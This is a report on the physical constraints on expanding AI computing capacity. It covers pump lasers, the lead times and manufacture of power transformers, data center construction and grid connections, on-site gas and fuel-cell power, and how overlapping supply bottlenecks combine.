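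When each copy of a model fits in one rack, the copies need almost no optical bandwidth between racks. Even a rack producing a million tokens a second would send out only about four megabytes of text a second, and a single 800-gigabit-per-second link could carry 25,000 times as much. A company that found a better algorithm for such a model could therefore install racks wherever it had space and power, with only a modest outside connection.

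Some developers instead want several distant sites to work as one cluster, partly because it is hard to get enough power in one place. That requires *pump lasers*, which strengthen light along long fibers. Lumentum, which estimates its share of this market at 70 to 80 percent, was effectively sold out of them in August and planned to quadruple shipments over the following quarters. Hurlston gave the example of a cloud company that could double the long-distance network capacity it had built in ten years by connecting just two AI sites.

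Clusters now running already have their optical links, so a developer could start a new training run on one of them the day after a sudden AI advance. A much larger run would need a cluster with more lasers than any existing one, and most of the lasers due before 2029 already have buyers.

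## Why does a large power transformer take years to arrive?

A large data center draws its electricity from the grid through power transformers, which have one of the longest waits of anything AI depends on. In mid-2025, American buyers waited nearly two and a half years on average. Factories can build a transformer in about a year or less, so a typical order spends more time in the queue than in production.

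### Large and small transformers

A transformer changes the voltage of an alternating current. It has two coils around a shared steel core. Current in the first coil reverses direction many times a second, so the core's magnetism keeps changing, and this produces a voltage in the second coil. A second coil with a tenth as many turns as the first gives a tenth of the voltage and can carry ten times the current. Grids use high voltage over long distances because a wire loses energy in proportion to the square of the current. Sending the same power at ten times the voltage takes a tenth of the current, which cuts the loss to a hundredth.

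*Generator step-up transformers* raise the voltage where power plants feed the grid, and *power transformers* at substations lower it again in stages. In 2014 the US Department of Energy (DOE) called a unit large if it could handle at least 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly 100 megawatts. Such units weigh 100 to 400 tons. *Distribution transformers*, which sit on poles or concrete pads, lower the voltage for customers. They make up nearly 98 percent of the units Americans buy, according to *Transformer troubles*, an article by Thomas, Boucher and Mendrek-Laske for the research firm Wood Mackenzie.

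An AI data center needs a few large transformers at its substation to take power from the high-voltage lines, and many smaller *pad-mount* transformers beside its buildings to lower the voltage further. Invezz's *US data center electrical equipment market to reach $65B by 2030* (2026) gives a Wood Mackenzie forecast that the largest data center operators will need 9,395 pad-mounts in 2030, up from 1,573 in 2025. Pad-mounts arrive sooner, but they can't replace the large units because they can't handle transmission voltages.

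### How a factory builds one

The buyer first approves a list of manufacturers and asks them for bids. Each utility has its own specifications, so engineers design each large unit for a specific place on the grid, and the buyer checks the drawings before work begins.

*Reliable Manufacturing Process* (2024), a training presentation by the manufacturer Prolec GE Waukesha, lays out the order of the production steps that follow. Workers wind insulated copper conductor into coils, largely by hand, guiding it onto a cylinder that a machine slowly turns. Other workers cut thin sheets of *grain-oriented electrical steel*, whose crystals line up so that it magnetizes easily in one direction, and stack them into a core. Copper and this steel account for more than half of a large unit's cost, according to DOE figures.

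Workers fit the finished coils onto the core and put the assembly in a drying chamber to remove moisture, which weakens the paper and pressboard insulation. The insulation naturally holds 8 to 10 percent moisture by weight, according to the American manufacturer Virginia Transformer. Drying a 220-kilovolt unit with hot air and vacuum can take more than seven days, and larger units take longer, according to the engineering reference site Your Electrical Guide. Virginia Transformer uses hot vapor to speed up drying.

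Workers then lower the assembly into a steel tank, fill the tank with oil and test the transformer at voltages well above those it will normally carry. If the insulation fails, they may have to take the unit apart again. Moving the finished transformer requires special railcars or trailers, and often a ship.

Factories can shorten the drying and testing queues by buying more chambers and test equipment. Winding and assembly are harder to speed up because they depend on skilled workers, and custom designs keep those workers from repeating the same job. Even small distribution transformers come in more than 80,000 designs, according to an estimate cited in *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024), a report by the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives that advises the US president. One large manufacturer told the council that more standardization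 could raise output at its existing plants "by a significant factor".

### How long buyers wait

Wood Mackenzie has the most complete series on waiting times. Chopra and Boucher's *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* puts the average wait at around 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 in 2024, with a range of 80 to 210 for large units. Schwartz's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* gives a higher average of about 150 weeks over two quarters, which was apparently the peak. The 2025 figures come from Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025).

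| Period | Power transformers | Generator step-up units | Pad-mount units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | about 50 weeks | about 50 weeks | |
| 2024, average | about 120 weeks | about 120 weeks | |
| 2024, peak | about 150 weeks | about 150 weeks | about 75 weeks |
| First quarter of 2025 | 138 weeks | 148 weeks | 30 weeks (three-phase) |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 128 weeks | 143 weeks | 46 weeks (three-phase) |

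These figures are measured from when the manufacturer receives the order, so they exclude the bidding beforehand. Some reports round the last step-up figure to 144.

Lead times for distribution transformers of all kinds averaged about 30 weeks in the second quarter of 2025, down from a peak above 100 weeks in 2023, according to *Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (Cuthrell, 2025). The wait is longer for data centers, which use the larger three-phase pad-mounts. In 2026 the contractor Terrapin Construction Group was waiting 40 to 65 weeks for pad-mounts and 52 to 80 weeks for medium-voltage switchgear, which switches and protects circuits. The law firm Foley & Lardner quotes these ranges, which come from one company's orders.

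Waits for large transformers seem to have stopped growing. Rystad Energy's *Grid Equipment Market Outlook*, a 2026 survey by an energy research firm, found lead times of over 12 months for most power transformers and over 24 months for the largest. According to the trade newsletter Power Peak Digest, Rystad saw little further growth in waits or prices over the past year. The Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026) gives a November figure of two and a half years, but this matches the mid-2025 average and may repeat it.

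The longest waits are mostly for the largest or most specialized transformers. Andreas Schierenbeck, chief executive of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, said in January that the maximum wait was 40 months, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In May, pv magazine reported that the consulting firm PwC estimated a four-year wait for high-capacity units. Another Hitachi executive told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units took three to six years.

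Patrick Tarver, a broker who sells transformers from many factories, denies that there is a shortage. He blames long waits on utilities' approval rules, which keep them from buying from unfamiliar manufacturers. In POWER's *Transformers in 2026*, he said he could deliver a standard substation unit within 12 to 14 months of the buyer approving the drawings. Tarver profits if buyers believe this, and he measures from a later point than Wood Mackenzie does. But his figure is close to the industry's 2021 average, which suggests that a factory with a free production slot still needs only about a year.

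### Why supply fell behind

US demand for generator step-up transformers rose 274 percent between 2019 and 2025, and demand for power transformers at substations rose 116 percent. The first increase came mainly from solar and wind power, because each new plant needs a step-up unit (Boucher, Thomas and Mendrek-Laske, *Mind the gap*). Solar farms also need about five times the transformer capacity of a conventional plant to supply the same amount of electricity in a year. By NIAC's calculation, 5,000 megawatts of solar panels averaging 18 percent of capacity produce as much as a 1,000-megawatt conventional plant running 90 percent of the time. Utilities were also replacing old units, many of them past their design life of 35 to 40 years.

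Cuthrell reports that Wood Mackenzie projected that supply in 2025 would fall 30 percent short of demand for power transformers and 47 percent short for step-up transformers. About 80 percent of the power transformers Americans buy come from abroad, and only one US company, Cleveland-Cliffs, makes the steel for their cores.

Manufacturers say they can't hire enough people to expand. Many plants are in rural areas with few available workers, and new employees need long training. The shortage also prevents manufacturers from adding a shift, the quickest way to raise output.

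Fear of overcapacity held back investment too. Companies that expanded during the housing boom of 2004 to 2007 suffered badly when demand collapsed in 2008. A new factory can take decades to pay for itself, and Chopra and Boucher note that existing makers already earn high margins with full order books. Schwartz estimated that margins on power transformers had quadrupled since 2020. Wood Mackenzie's Ben Boucher told the trade site Channel Dive that by 2026 some manufacturers were asking whether data centers were a short-lived bubble.

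R Street Institute's *The Transformer Shortage Has a Washington Backstory* attributes the shortage to changing federal efficiency rules, which gave manufacturers reason to postpone investment. The rules finalized in 2024 apply to distribution transformers, so this argument explains the shortage of these smaller units better than the shortage of large power transformers.

### New factories

Manufacturers have committed nearly $2 billion to North American transformer plants since 2023.

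| Plant | Product | Investment | Production starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens Energy, North Carolina | Large power transformers | $421 million | Early 2027 |
| Eaton, South Carolina | Three-phase transformers | $340 million | 2027 |
| Hitachi Energy, Virginia | Large power transformers | $457 million | 2028 |
| Hitachi Energy, Mississippi | 10–160 MVA, up to 230 kilovolts | $528 million | 2029 |

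Hitachi announced the Mississippi plant in September 2026, and *Hitachi to double US production of small and medium-sized power transformers* (Walton, 2026) describes what it will make. Construction was due to begin late that year, according to *Transformer Supply Crunch Isn't Solved by 2029* (Kowalski, 2026), so the first transformers will come more than two years later. Hitachi already has a factory six miles away, and a company without one would probably need longer. A plant ordered after a sudden AI advance in December 2026 would therefore deliver little before 2029 or 2030.

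Extending an existing plant costs less than building a new one. Virginia Transformer is spending $40 million to raise its output in Georgia by 70 percent. Rystad expected manufacturers worldwide to add nearly 200,000 MVA of capacity in 2026, much more than the American plants in the table could account for.

Forecasts for 2030 disagree about whether this will be enough. In 2025 Wood Mackenzie expected the shortfall to shrink to 5 percent for power transformers and 14 percent for step-up units, partly because Congress had cut support for solar and wind. Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*, reports a gloomier estimate from November 2026 by Yury Dvorkin and Boyu Yao of Johns Hopkins University. They expect the United States to be almost 15 percent short of transformers over the next four years if demand stays high, and 25 percent short if a trade disruption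 also cuts off materials, but they found no shortage if demand grows modestly. Data centers could cause up to two-thirds of the expected equipment gap, so an AI advance that set off a data center building boom would push the country towards their worse cases.

### Getting one sooner

Buyers have found several ways to shorten the wait. Some pay a premium for factory slots before they have chosen a site. Schwartz describes utilities that commit to quantities and basic ratings years ahead, then settle the details 16 weeks before production starts. European utilities make purchase commitments of five to ten years, which have already taken up much of the manufacturers' capacity. American utilities find such long commitments harder to make because they rarely know their needs that far ahead and depend on regulators to let them recover the cost.

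Other buyers refurbish old transformers or import more, although US tariffs raise the price of foreign units. Mexico supplies about a third of American transformer imports by value. Standard designs would help in the longer run because units would be interchangeable. NIAC also proposed a government reserve that would buy transformers whenever factories had spare capacity. In *A Transformer Shortage Threatens the Age of Electricity*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Gordon (2026) doubts that a useful stockpile is feasible while designs vary so much, and expects the shortage to last through 2030.

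A rich AI company can also try to pay for earlier delivery. European buyers recently paid $30,000 to $35,000 per MVA for mid-sized transformers, according to Power Peak Digest. If a gigawatt of data centers needs 5,000 MVA of large transformers, including some spares and the units at every stage from the power plant to the site, they would cost at most $175 million at those prices. That is about 0.35 percent of Patel's $50 billion figure for a gigawatt of AI capacity, so an AI company could pay several times the normal price with little effect on its total costs.

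In *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026), Dvorkin predicts that manufacturers will deliver first to whoever pays the highest premium. He says utilities would then have to outbid data center developers, and their customers would pay through higher bills. Nobody has published figures on how often developers already displace utilities.

A buyer can't easily take over a half-built transformer, because its voltages and dimensions were chosen for another customer's substation. A production slot is easier to transfer before the design is final. An AI company that bought a slot with production due to begin in four months might have its transformer in a little over a year, but it would still need a grid connection or its own power plant to use it.

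Even a large group of AI companies could buy enough production slots, at least for now. At 5,000 MVA per gigawatt, the 20 gigawatts that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026 would need 100,000 MVA of transformers, half of the new factory capacity that Rystad expected that year. New factories take time to reach full output, and buyers around the world compete for it. But utilities and renewable developers still hold many slots that AI companies could buy, much as phone makers held most of the advanced wafers in 2024. That supply is shrinking as data centers take more of the market. Wood Mackenzie expects data centers to make up as much as 40 percent of the US electrical equipment market by 2030, compared with under 2 percent around 2020. Some of the utilities' slots are for replacing aging transformers, and utilities that lost those slots would have to run the old transformers for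 longer.

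## How long does it take to build and power a data center?

Once construction begins, a company can usually have a data center running in one to two years, but getting electricity to the site can take much longer. A new high-voltage line often takes more than seven years, and in several metropolitan areas large customers wait seven to ten years for a grid connection. Developers who can't wait that long generate their own power or look for sites that already have it.

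A data center's size can be given as *IT power*, the most that its computing equipment can draw, or as *facility power*, which also covers cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) usually sets facility power at 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power. Patel's estimate that the United States would add 20 gigawatts in 2026 is for IT power, so the grid and on-site plants would have to supply about 25 gigawatts.

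### Construction

Builders clear the land, put up a shell, and install cooling and electrical equipment before most of the servers arrive. The work inside takes a large part of the total time. Epoch AI allows 150 days between a finished roof and the first live operation.

| Project | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus | Start of construction | Cluster complete | 122 days |
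| DataOne, New Jersey, first 50 MW | Public announcement of targets | All 50 MW complete | 10–11 months |
| Typical large data center | Start of construction | In use | 1–2 years |
| Gigawatt campus | Start of construction | 1 GW of facility power | 1–3.6 years |
| New data center, including preparation | Purchase of the land | Delivery | Can exceed 4 years |

xAI saved time on Colossus by reusing a building. It put the cluster in an idled appliance factory in Memphis that, by Patel's account, had a gas line right beside it. It also ran gas turbines on the site, so it did not have to wait for the grid to supply all its power. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* adds that xAI may have installed many of the turbines before it had permits. Contractors had reportedly told the company to expect two years.

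In March 2025, the developer DataOne set out to deliver the first 50 megawatts of its New Jersey project to the cloud company Nebius in four months, using precast and prefabricated parts. Knuhtsen, Barkin and Ontiveros (2026), who followed the site by satellite for SemiAnalysis, estimate in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* that DataOne finished in January or February 2026, which they still call very fast by industry standards. The shell went up very quickly, but the project was delayed because some suppliers delivered late and the cooling equipment took months to install.

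Companies build the largest campuses in phases, so some computing capacity is available years before the last building opens. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, was corn and soybean fields in early 2024. According to *These Data Centers Are Getting Really, Really Big*, its first seven buildings, out of a planned 30, eventually drew about 525 megawatts. Epoch AI estimates that the campus had 1,037 megawatts of IT power by November 2026, when Amazon was still expanding it. OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, grew from about 0.3 gigawatts in April 2026 to 0.8 in November.

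The range of 1 to 3.6 years for a gigawatt comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It was based on projections, because no AI data center had then reached that size. Epoch AI expected five American sites to pass a gigawatt of facility power between January and July 2026. Its November 2026 estimates of IT power imply that New Carlisle and xAI's Colossus 2 had done so, and that Abilene probably had too. Meta's Prometheus, at 676 megawatts of IT power, and Microsoft's lower-ranked site near Atlanta had not. About one estimate in five is off by a factor of more than 1.4, so this is only a rough check on the projections.

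Expected completion dates have moved both later and earlier. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's largest campus, in Wisconsin, to be fully running by September 2027, but a year later it had changed its estimate to the second quarter of 2028. Epoch AI first expected Meta's Hyperion, in Louisiana, to be finished in late 2029 or 2030, but now expects the planned buildout to finish in 2028.

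### Connecting to the grid

To get a grid connection, a developer first applies to the utility or grid operator, stating where the site is, how much power it will draw and when, and pays for a study. In Texas, Senate Bill 6 now requires large customers to show that they control their site and to pay at least $100,000 for the study.

Engineers then add the new load to a computer model of the grid and check whether any line or transformer would overload, for example on the hottest day of the year with another line out of service. They list the equipment the grid needs, and the utility and the customer agree on who pays for it. Next the utility orders and installs the equipment, which might be one substation or many miles of new line. Finally, technicians test the protective equipment and *energize* the connection, often in stages as buildings open.

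Power plants go through a similar process in a separate queue, which Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2025) tracks. The American Public Power Association reports that, according to figures released in July 2026 by Berkeley Lab, a US government laboratory, the median plant in 2025 took well over three years to get from application to signed agreement and more than five to reach commercial operation. Advanced Energy United (2026), a business group, gives a median of 60 months in the queue, compared with 20 in 2005. *2026 ISO Dynamics and Market Trends*, by the energy data firm Enverus, found an average of 4.9 years among projects that reached construction or operation in 2025. Gas plants averaged 3.4 years and wind farms eight.

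These waits cover only projects that developers did not withdraw. By the end of 2025, developers had withdrawn 75 percent of the capacity they had applied to connect between 2000 and 2020, and only 13 percent was operating. Every withdrawal can change which upgrades the remaining projects need, so speculative applications slow down serious ones. The queue shrank by about a tenth in 2025, and Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) found that timelines shortened in the first half of 2026.

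A data center joins the queue of power plants waiting to connect to the grid only if it wants to sell electricity, but it depends on the plants in that queue. In 2025, PJM, the largest American grid operator, could not buy enough future generating capacity to meet its projected demand, according to Works in Progress' *What's really slowing down the AI buildout*.

There is less evidence on how long large consumers wait for a grid connection, and much of it comes from industry analysts. Knuhtsen and colleagues give waits of seven to ten years in multiple metropolitan areas, close to the ten years that *From Grid to Chip* gave for Amsterdam and Tokyo. These places have the most crowded grids, and a rural site beside a high-capacity power line may connect much sooner. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, compared the locations of planned data centers with local grid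 congestion and connection times. It estimated that grid constraints could delay about 20 percent of the data center capacity planned worldwide by 2030.

Speculation also inflates the queue of customers waiting for power. In April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing requests from large customers for more than 410 gigawatts, nearly five times the state's record demand, and data centers accounted for over 87 percent of that. Knuhtsen and colleagues judged 311 gigawatts of the data center requests to be phantom demand. That leaves roughly 45 gigawatts of serious requests, which is still more than half of the state's record demand.

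### New lines, and better use of old ones

New power lines are the slowest upgrades. According to IEA's *Electricity 2026* (2026), new grid infrastructure takes 5 to 15 years to plan, permit and complete. Utilities can get more capacity from existing lines in less time.

| Upgrade | What it does | Added capacity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic line rating | Lets a line carry more when the weather cools it | 20–30% | 1–2 years |
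| Advanced power flow control | Steers current onto less crowded lines | 10–20% | 2–3 years |
| Reconductoring | Hangs better wires along an existing route | 50–100% | 3–4 years |
| Voltage uprating | Runs a line at a higher voltage | 100–200% | 4–7 years |
| New high-voltage line | | | 7 years or more |

A utility can't add these gains together, because several of the methods relieve the same bottleneck. The cheapest method also depends on the weather, and it helps least on hot, still afternoons, when air conditioners push up demand.

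American companies completed 322 miles of high-voltage line in 2024, the third-lowest total in 15 years, according to figures quoted by Quartz (2026).

China has built far more power supply than the United States. According to *China Built the Grid Under the AI War*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, China added 434 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 gigawatts of generation and storage of all kinds. Wind and solar plants run well below their maximum most of the time, but the gap is still large. Fortune (2025) quotes the technology analyst Rui Ma, who toured China's AI centers and found that people there "treated energy availability as a given". That is a visitor's impression, not a measurement of connection times. Epoch AI estimates that 30 gigawatts of AI data centers would use about 5 percent of average US generating capacity and 2.5 percent of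 China's.

China has plentiful electricity but not the largest AI data centers. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. US export controls limit the chips that Chinese companies can buy.

### Generating power on the site

A developer that can't wait for the grid can build its own power plant, usually one that burns natural gas. The most efficient kind is the *combined-cycle* plant, in which burning gas spins one turbine and the exhaust heat makes steam to spin another. It costs about $1,500 per kilowatt of capacity. Only three companies, GE Vernova, Mitsubishi and Siemens Energy, make the large turbines, and together they could produce about 60 gigawatts a year for all customers, including those outside the data center industry.

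Gas turbine makers' order books are full. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter that summarizes the IEA's 2026 findings, gives a lead time of five years for gas turbines and two to three years for transformers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say GE Vernova is booked out for three to four years on its main equipment lines. A large turbine ordered after a jump in December 2026 would therefore arrive between late 2029 and late 2031, unless the developer could buy someone else's place in the queue. Large technology companies hold some of those places. Patel said in March that Google was spending part of its 2026 budget on deposits for turbines due in 2028 and 2029.

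Developers can bypass the three big manufacturers by using smaller machines. Patel counted 16 makers of gas-fueled generating equipment. Some turn aircraft engines into turbines, and others make the piston engines that drive ships and trucks. Nebius uses ship engines to power a data center for Microsoft in New Jersey. Bloom Energy makes *fuel cells*, which turn gas into electricity through a chemical reaction instead of burning it, and Patel thought it could expand production quickly. He did not give delivery times for any of these. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026) reports that jet engines ordered in 2025 would arrive between 2028 and 2030, so aircraft engines may already be backlogged.

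These alternatives can cost as much as $3,500 per kilowatt, but an AI company can easily afford that. A gigawatt of chips needs about 1.25 gigawatts of facility power, or 1.5 gigawatts of generators if the owner keeps 20 percent in reserve. Paying $3,500 per kilowatt instead of $1,500 adds about $3 billion. Patel estimated that a gigawatt of AI computing rents for roughly $10 billion a year, so the more expensive generators pay for themselves if they bring the data center into use four months sooner. (This leaves out the extra fuel that less efficient machines burn.)

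Money does not remove every obstacle. Oracle and the developer STACK are building a campus for OpenAI in New Mexico, and they first planned to power it with two separate gas plants. Each was planned to emit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the level at which stricter federal rules apply. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March 2026, after about 7,155 public comments, the regulators ordered a hearing. Oracle withdrew the plans in April and applied to use Bloom's fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year.

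The fuel cells still needed gas from a pipeline that nobody had built. The state refused to let the pipeline cross public land, and in May federal regulators opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, but Oracle told investors in June that it would hand over the first capacity in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's November list still gives 2028 as the completion date for the whole campus.

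On-site gas plants also respond poorly to AI's electricity demand, which can rise and fall very quickly when thousands of chips work in step. For this reason, IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* (2026) describes on-site batteries as a critical technology for the next generation of AI data centers.

The IEA counted 70 gigawatts of proposed on-site power for data centers worldwide, but only 5.6 gigawatts under construction. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, puts proposed natural gas projects in the United States alone at 47 gigawatts. The research firm Sightline Climate found that only 3 percent of large data centers due in 2026 would use only on-site power, according to Latitude Media (2026). Most of the biggest projects will combine on-site power with a grid connection, as Abilene does by starting on gas and connecting to the grid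 later.

### Using less power at peak hours

Grids have spare capacity almost all the time, because utilities size them for a few extreme hours a year. A data center that promises to cut its use during those hours can connect without waiting for major upgrades. The IEA calls this a *non-firm* connection and estimates that such agreements could make room on the world's grids for 750 to 900 gigawatts of projects already at an advanced stage.

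Researchers at Duke University estimated that the United States could supply nearly 100 gigawatts of new demand if users cut their consumption by 0.5 percent over a year, in planned periods averaging under three hours (Mother Jones, 2025). That is equivalent to about 44 hours of full use. Patel estimates 200 gigawatts, or 20 percent of a grid of roughly a terawatt, if enough batteries or rarely used power plants cover the peaks. He concedes that the regulatory side is difficult.

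A data center can meet such a promise by using batteries or pausing work. If batteries cost $100 per kilowatt-hour before installation, enough to run a one-gigawatt site for three hours would cost about $375 million. Pausing all work for 44 hours a year would cost roughly $50 million in lost rent, at Patel's price. Training runs can stop and resume, but customers who use AI in their daily work might not accept an outage on the hottest day of the year.

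The longest cut in grid power matters more than the average one. A three-hour battery is little use in a heat wave that strains the grid for two days, and enough batteries to cover 20 hours would cost about $2.5 billion. Data centers have diesel generators for emergencies, but Epoch AI notes that gigawatt-scale generators could reach the federal threshold for strict pollution permits after running for only a few hours. An operator with enough spare chips in another region could move urgent work there and let the rest wait.

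A data center that cuts its power use at peak hours still has to wait for its own substation and large transformers. In mid-2025, American buyers waited nearly two and a half years for large transformers.

### Does power limit AI in the United States?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, starts from the premise that electricity is the "most acutely binding constraint" on growth in US computing capacity. Anthropic estimates that the US AI industry will need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, and calls meeting that need a significant challenge for a country whose electricity demand grew by less than 1 percent a year for two decades.

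Patel disagrees. He thinks power supply chains are much simpler than chip supply chains, and that developers will accept inefficient and expensive sources because electricity is a small part of the cost of computing. He estimated that doubling the price of power would raise the cost of running one of Nvidia's H100 chips from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour. He expects about half of the capacity that companies add at the end of the decade to generate its own power. Four Epoch AI researchers also argued in December 2025 that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think, in a newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

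Both sides agree that AI companies could pay more for electricity, but they disagree about how much equipment and construction that money can buy in time. If chipmakers reach the 200 gigawatts a year that Patel considers possible by 2030, and data centers generate power on site for half of that capacity, developers would need about 125 gigawatts of new on-site plants each year, before adding any reserve capacity. That is twice what the three large turbine makers could produce for the whole world. Engines, fuel cells, solar panels and batteries would have to supply the rest, starting from the 5.6 gigawatts that the IEA counts as under construction. Patel says manufacturers already have orders from data centers for hundreds of gigawatts, so supply may grow enough, but most of that capacity has yet to be built.

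Patel makes an exception for labor, which he calls a "humongous constraint". The 1.2-gigawatt Abilene project had about 5,000 workers at its peak. At that rate it would take over 400,000 people to build 100 gigawatts, and the United States has around 800,000 electricians. He expects companies to reduce the number of workers they need by having factories in Asia assemble whole rows of servers, with power and cooling attached, for crews to plug in. Companies already pay high wages and house workers near remote sites.

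Evidence from 2026 does not settle the argument, partly because people count different projects. Sightline expected 30 to 50 percent of the large data centers due that year to be late because of power constraints, equipment shortages and local opposition. In 2025, 26 percent of projects were delayed. Of at least 16 gigawatts planned worldwide, only 5 gigawatts were under construction. TechSpot (2026) and other outlets applied the forecast to the United States alone and described the projects as delayed or canceled, although Sightline had found only nine cancellations in total.

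Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that Sightline's list is full of early announcements of sites that were never likely to open in 2026. By their count, two large technology companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States. Their forecast for what the big cloud companies would build in North America by the end of 2026 changed by only about 1 percent in six months, and their forecast for rented sites changed by less than 5 percent. SemiAnalysis sells these forecasts, and their stability doesn't show that they are accurate, but the firm inspects individual sites and names the ones it expects to be late.

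SynMax, a satellite analysis company, also looked at individual sites and was more pessimistic, finding that about 40 percent of the AI data centers due in 2026 risked delay, some by more than three months. At a 1.4-gigawatt campus in Shackelford County, Texas, due in the second half of the year, early April images showed six cleared plots and signs of building on only one. Oracle and OpenAI said the project was on schedule. Oracle had already postponed some of its other OpenAI sites from 2027 to 2028, according to MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises*.

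Such delays have slowed but not stopped the expansion. Based on a satellite count, IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centers more than tripled in 18 months. The power record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Much of this growth uses land and connections that developers secured before the current rush, so it does not show how quickly they could add unplanned sites.

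After a jump in December 2026, the quickest way to add a new site would be to buy one that already had permits and a source of power. Construction would then take one to two years, so the site could open in 2028. Buyers would have some choice, because landowners have prepared many sites without finding a tenant, and some businesses already sell land with a grid connection. A developer starting with an empty field and no reserved equipment might wait until 2030 or later for large turbines, and longer for a grid connection in a crowded area.

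Companies could also use the power supply of existing data centers by replacing ordinary servers with AI chips. But a standard rack uses about 10 kilowatts, and a rack of Nvidia's Blackwell chips uses more than 100, so the owner would have to install liquid cooling and rebuild the hall's electrical supply. The same power would then run only a tenth as many racks.

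## Which constraint binds first, and how do the delays combine?

Delays that run in parallel do not add up, so a company that orders everything at once can open its data center when the slowest part is ready. Similarly, the world can make only as many AI systems as its scarcest component allows. That component has changed almost every year since 2023, and forecasters who treated one shortage as a lasting limit have been wrong.

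### Overlapping delays

Suppose a developer orders all the parts of a data center on the same day. The large transformer takes 30 months, roughly the average American wait in mid-2025. The building takes 18 months and the chips take eight. Once everything is ready, installing the servers takes three more months, the time that the cloud company CoreWeave reported in May 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Because the first three delays overlap, the site opens in month 33 instead of month 59, the sum of all four.

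If the builders finished in nine months instead of 18, the site would still open in month 33. If the transformer arrived in 15 months instead of 30, the site would open only 12 months earlier, in month 21, because the building would then be the last part to be ready. Project planners call the longest sequence of dependent steps the *critical path*, and only shortening a step on that path brings the opening forward.

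The number of AI systems the industry can make is limited by whichever input is sufficient for the fewest systems. If there are enough wafers for 100 systems a month, enough packaging for 90 and enough memory for 80, factories can finish 80. Doubling the memory supply raises output to 90, not 160, because packaging then runs out.

The slowest-growing input may not be the scarcest one today. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models how fast the world's AI chips can answer questions, which depends on how fast they calculate and how fast memory feeds them data. For now, memory speed limits most of the work of writing answers. But the chips' total memory speed is growing 4.1-fold a year and their total calculating speed 3.4-fold, so calculating speed sets the limit in the long run. If memory speed were half of what the chips could use, it would take almost four years to catch up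 at those rates.

### How the shortage moved

In 2023 the scarcest input was advanced packaging, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Epoch AI found that packaging was still the main limit on chip production in early 2025 and that memory then took its place. AI companies had little room to outbid other buyers for either, because the four largest designers of AI chips already used more than 90 percent of both in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate.

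CNAS instead says that power for data centers was the most common constraint in 2024 and 2025. This is compatible with Epoch AI's data, which concern only chip manufacturing. CNAS asks what stopped companies from adding computing capacity, which requires powered buildings as well as chips. The main constraint also varied between companies. Microsoft still named energy as its main concern in late 2025, but by early 2026 OpenAI executives said that chips had replaced power as theirs.

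One shortage can help cause the next. A company that expects to run out of power orders fewer chips, so chipmakers see less demand and add less capacity. CNAS describes this feedback, and the timing is consistent with it. TSMC used only about 70 percent of its 3-nanometer capacity in early 2025, then nearly all of it or more from late that year. TSMC and the main memory makers had also invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, so they had few new factories ready when orders rose. In November 2025 TSMC's chief executive said demand for its advanced processes was about three times what it could produce. However, weak phone and memory markets probably explain much of the earlier caution, and nobody has measured how much the power shortage added.

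By March 2026 the scarcest inputs were advanced wafers and memory, according to Chiam and colleagues, and packaging was tight but easing. Even so, analysts reportedly cut their forecast for Google's 2026 chip production from four million to three million because of a packaging shortage. Packaging stays close to its limit partly because, as Chiam and colleagues point out, TSMC has no reason to build packaging lines that its wafer factories cannot supply. Suppliers that plan this way leave little spare capacity anywhere, so after a sudden rise in demand, relieving one shortage would soon expose another.

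The list of constraints was growing again in late 2026. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) described memory shortages across several industries and the risk that manufacturers would eventually build too much. *AI infrastructure faces four hurdles* (Liu, 2026) reported that research firms at an October industry forum named power, construction speed, immature technologies and funding as obstacles in addition to chips.

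EUV machines may become the scarcest input by 2028 or 2029, as Patel forecasts, but only if cleanroom construction catches up on schedule.

### Forecasts based on one bottleneck

Forecasts of AI computing can go wrong when they assume that supply grows only as fast as its slowest-growing input. A calculator on a Stanford course page uses yearly growth rates of 45 percent for chip production, 35 percent for networks, 28 percent for memory bandwidth and 15 percent for energy, and so puts the growth of AI computing at 15 percent a year. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025.

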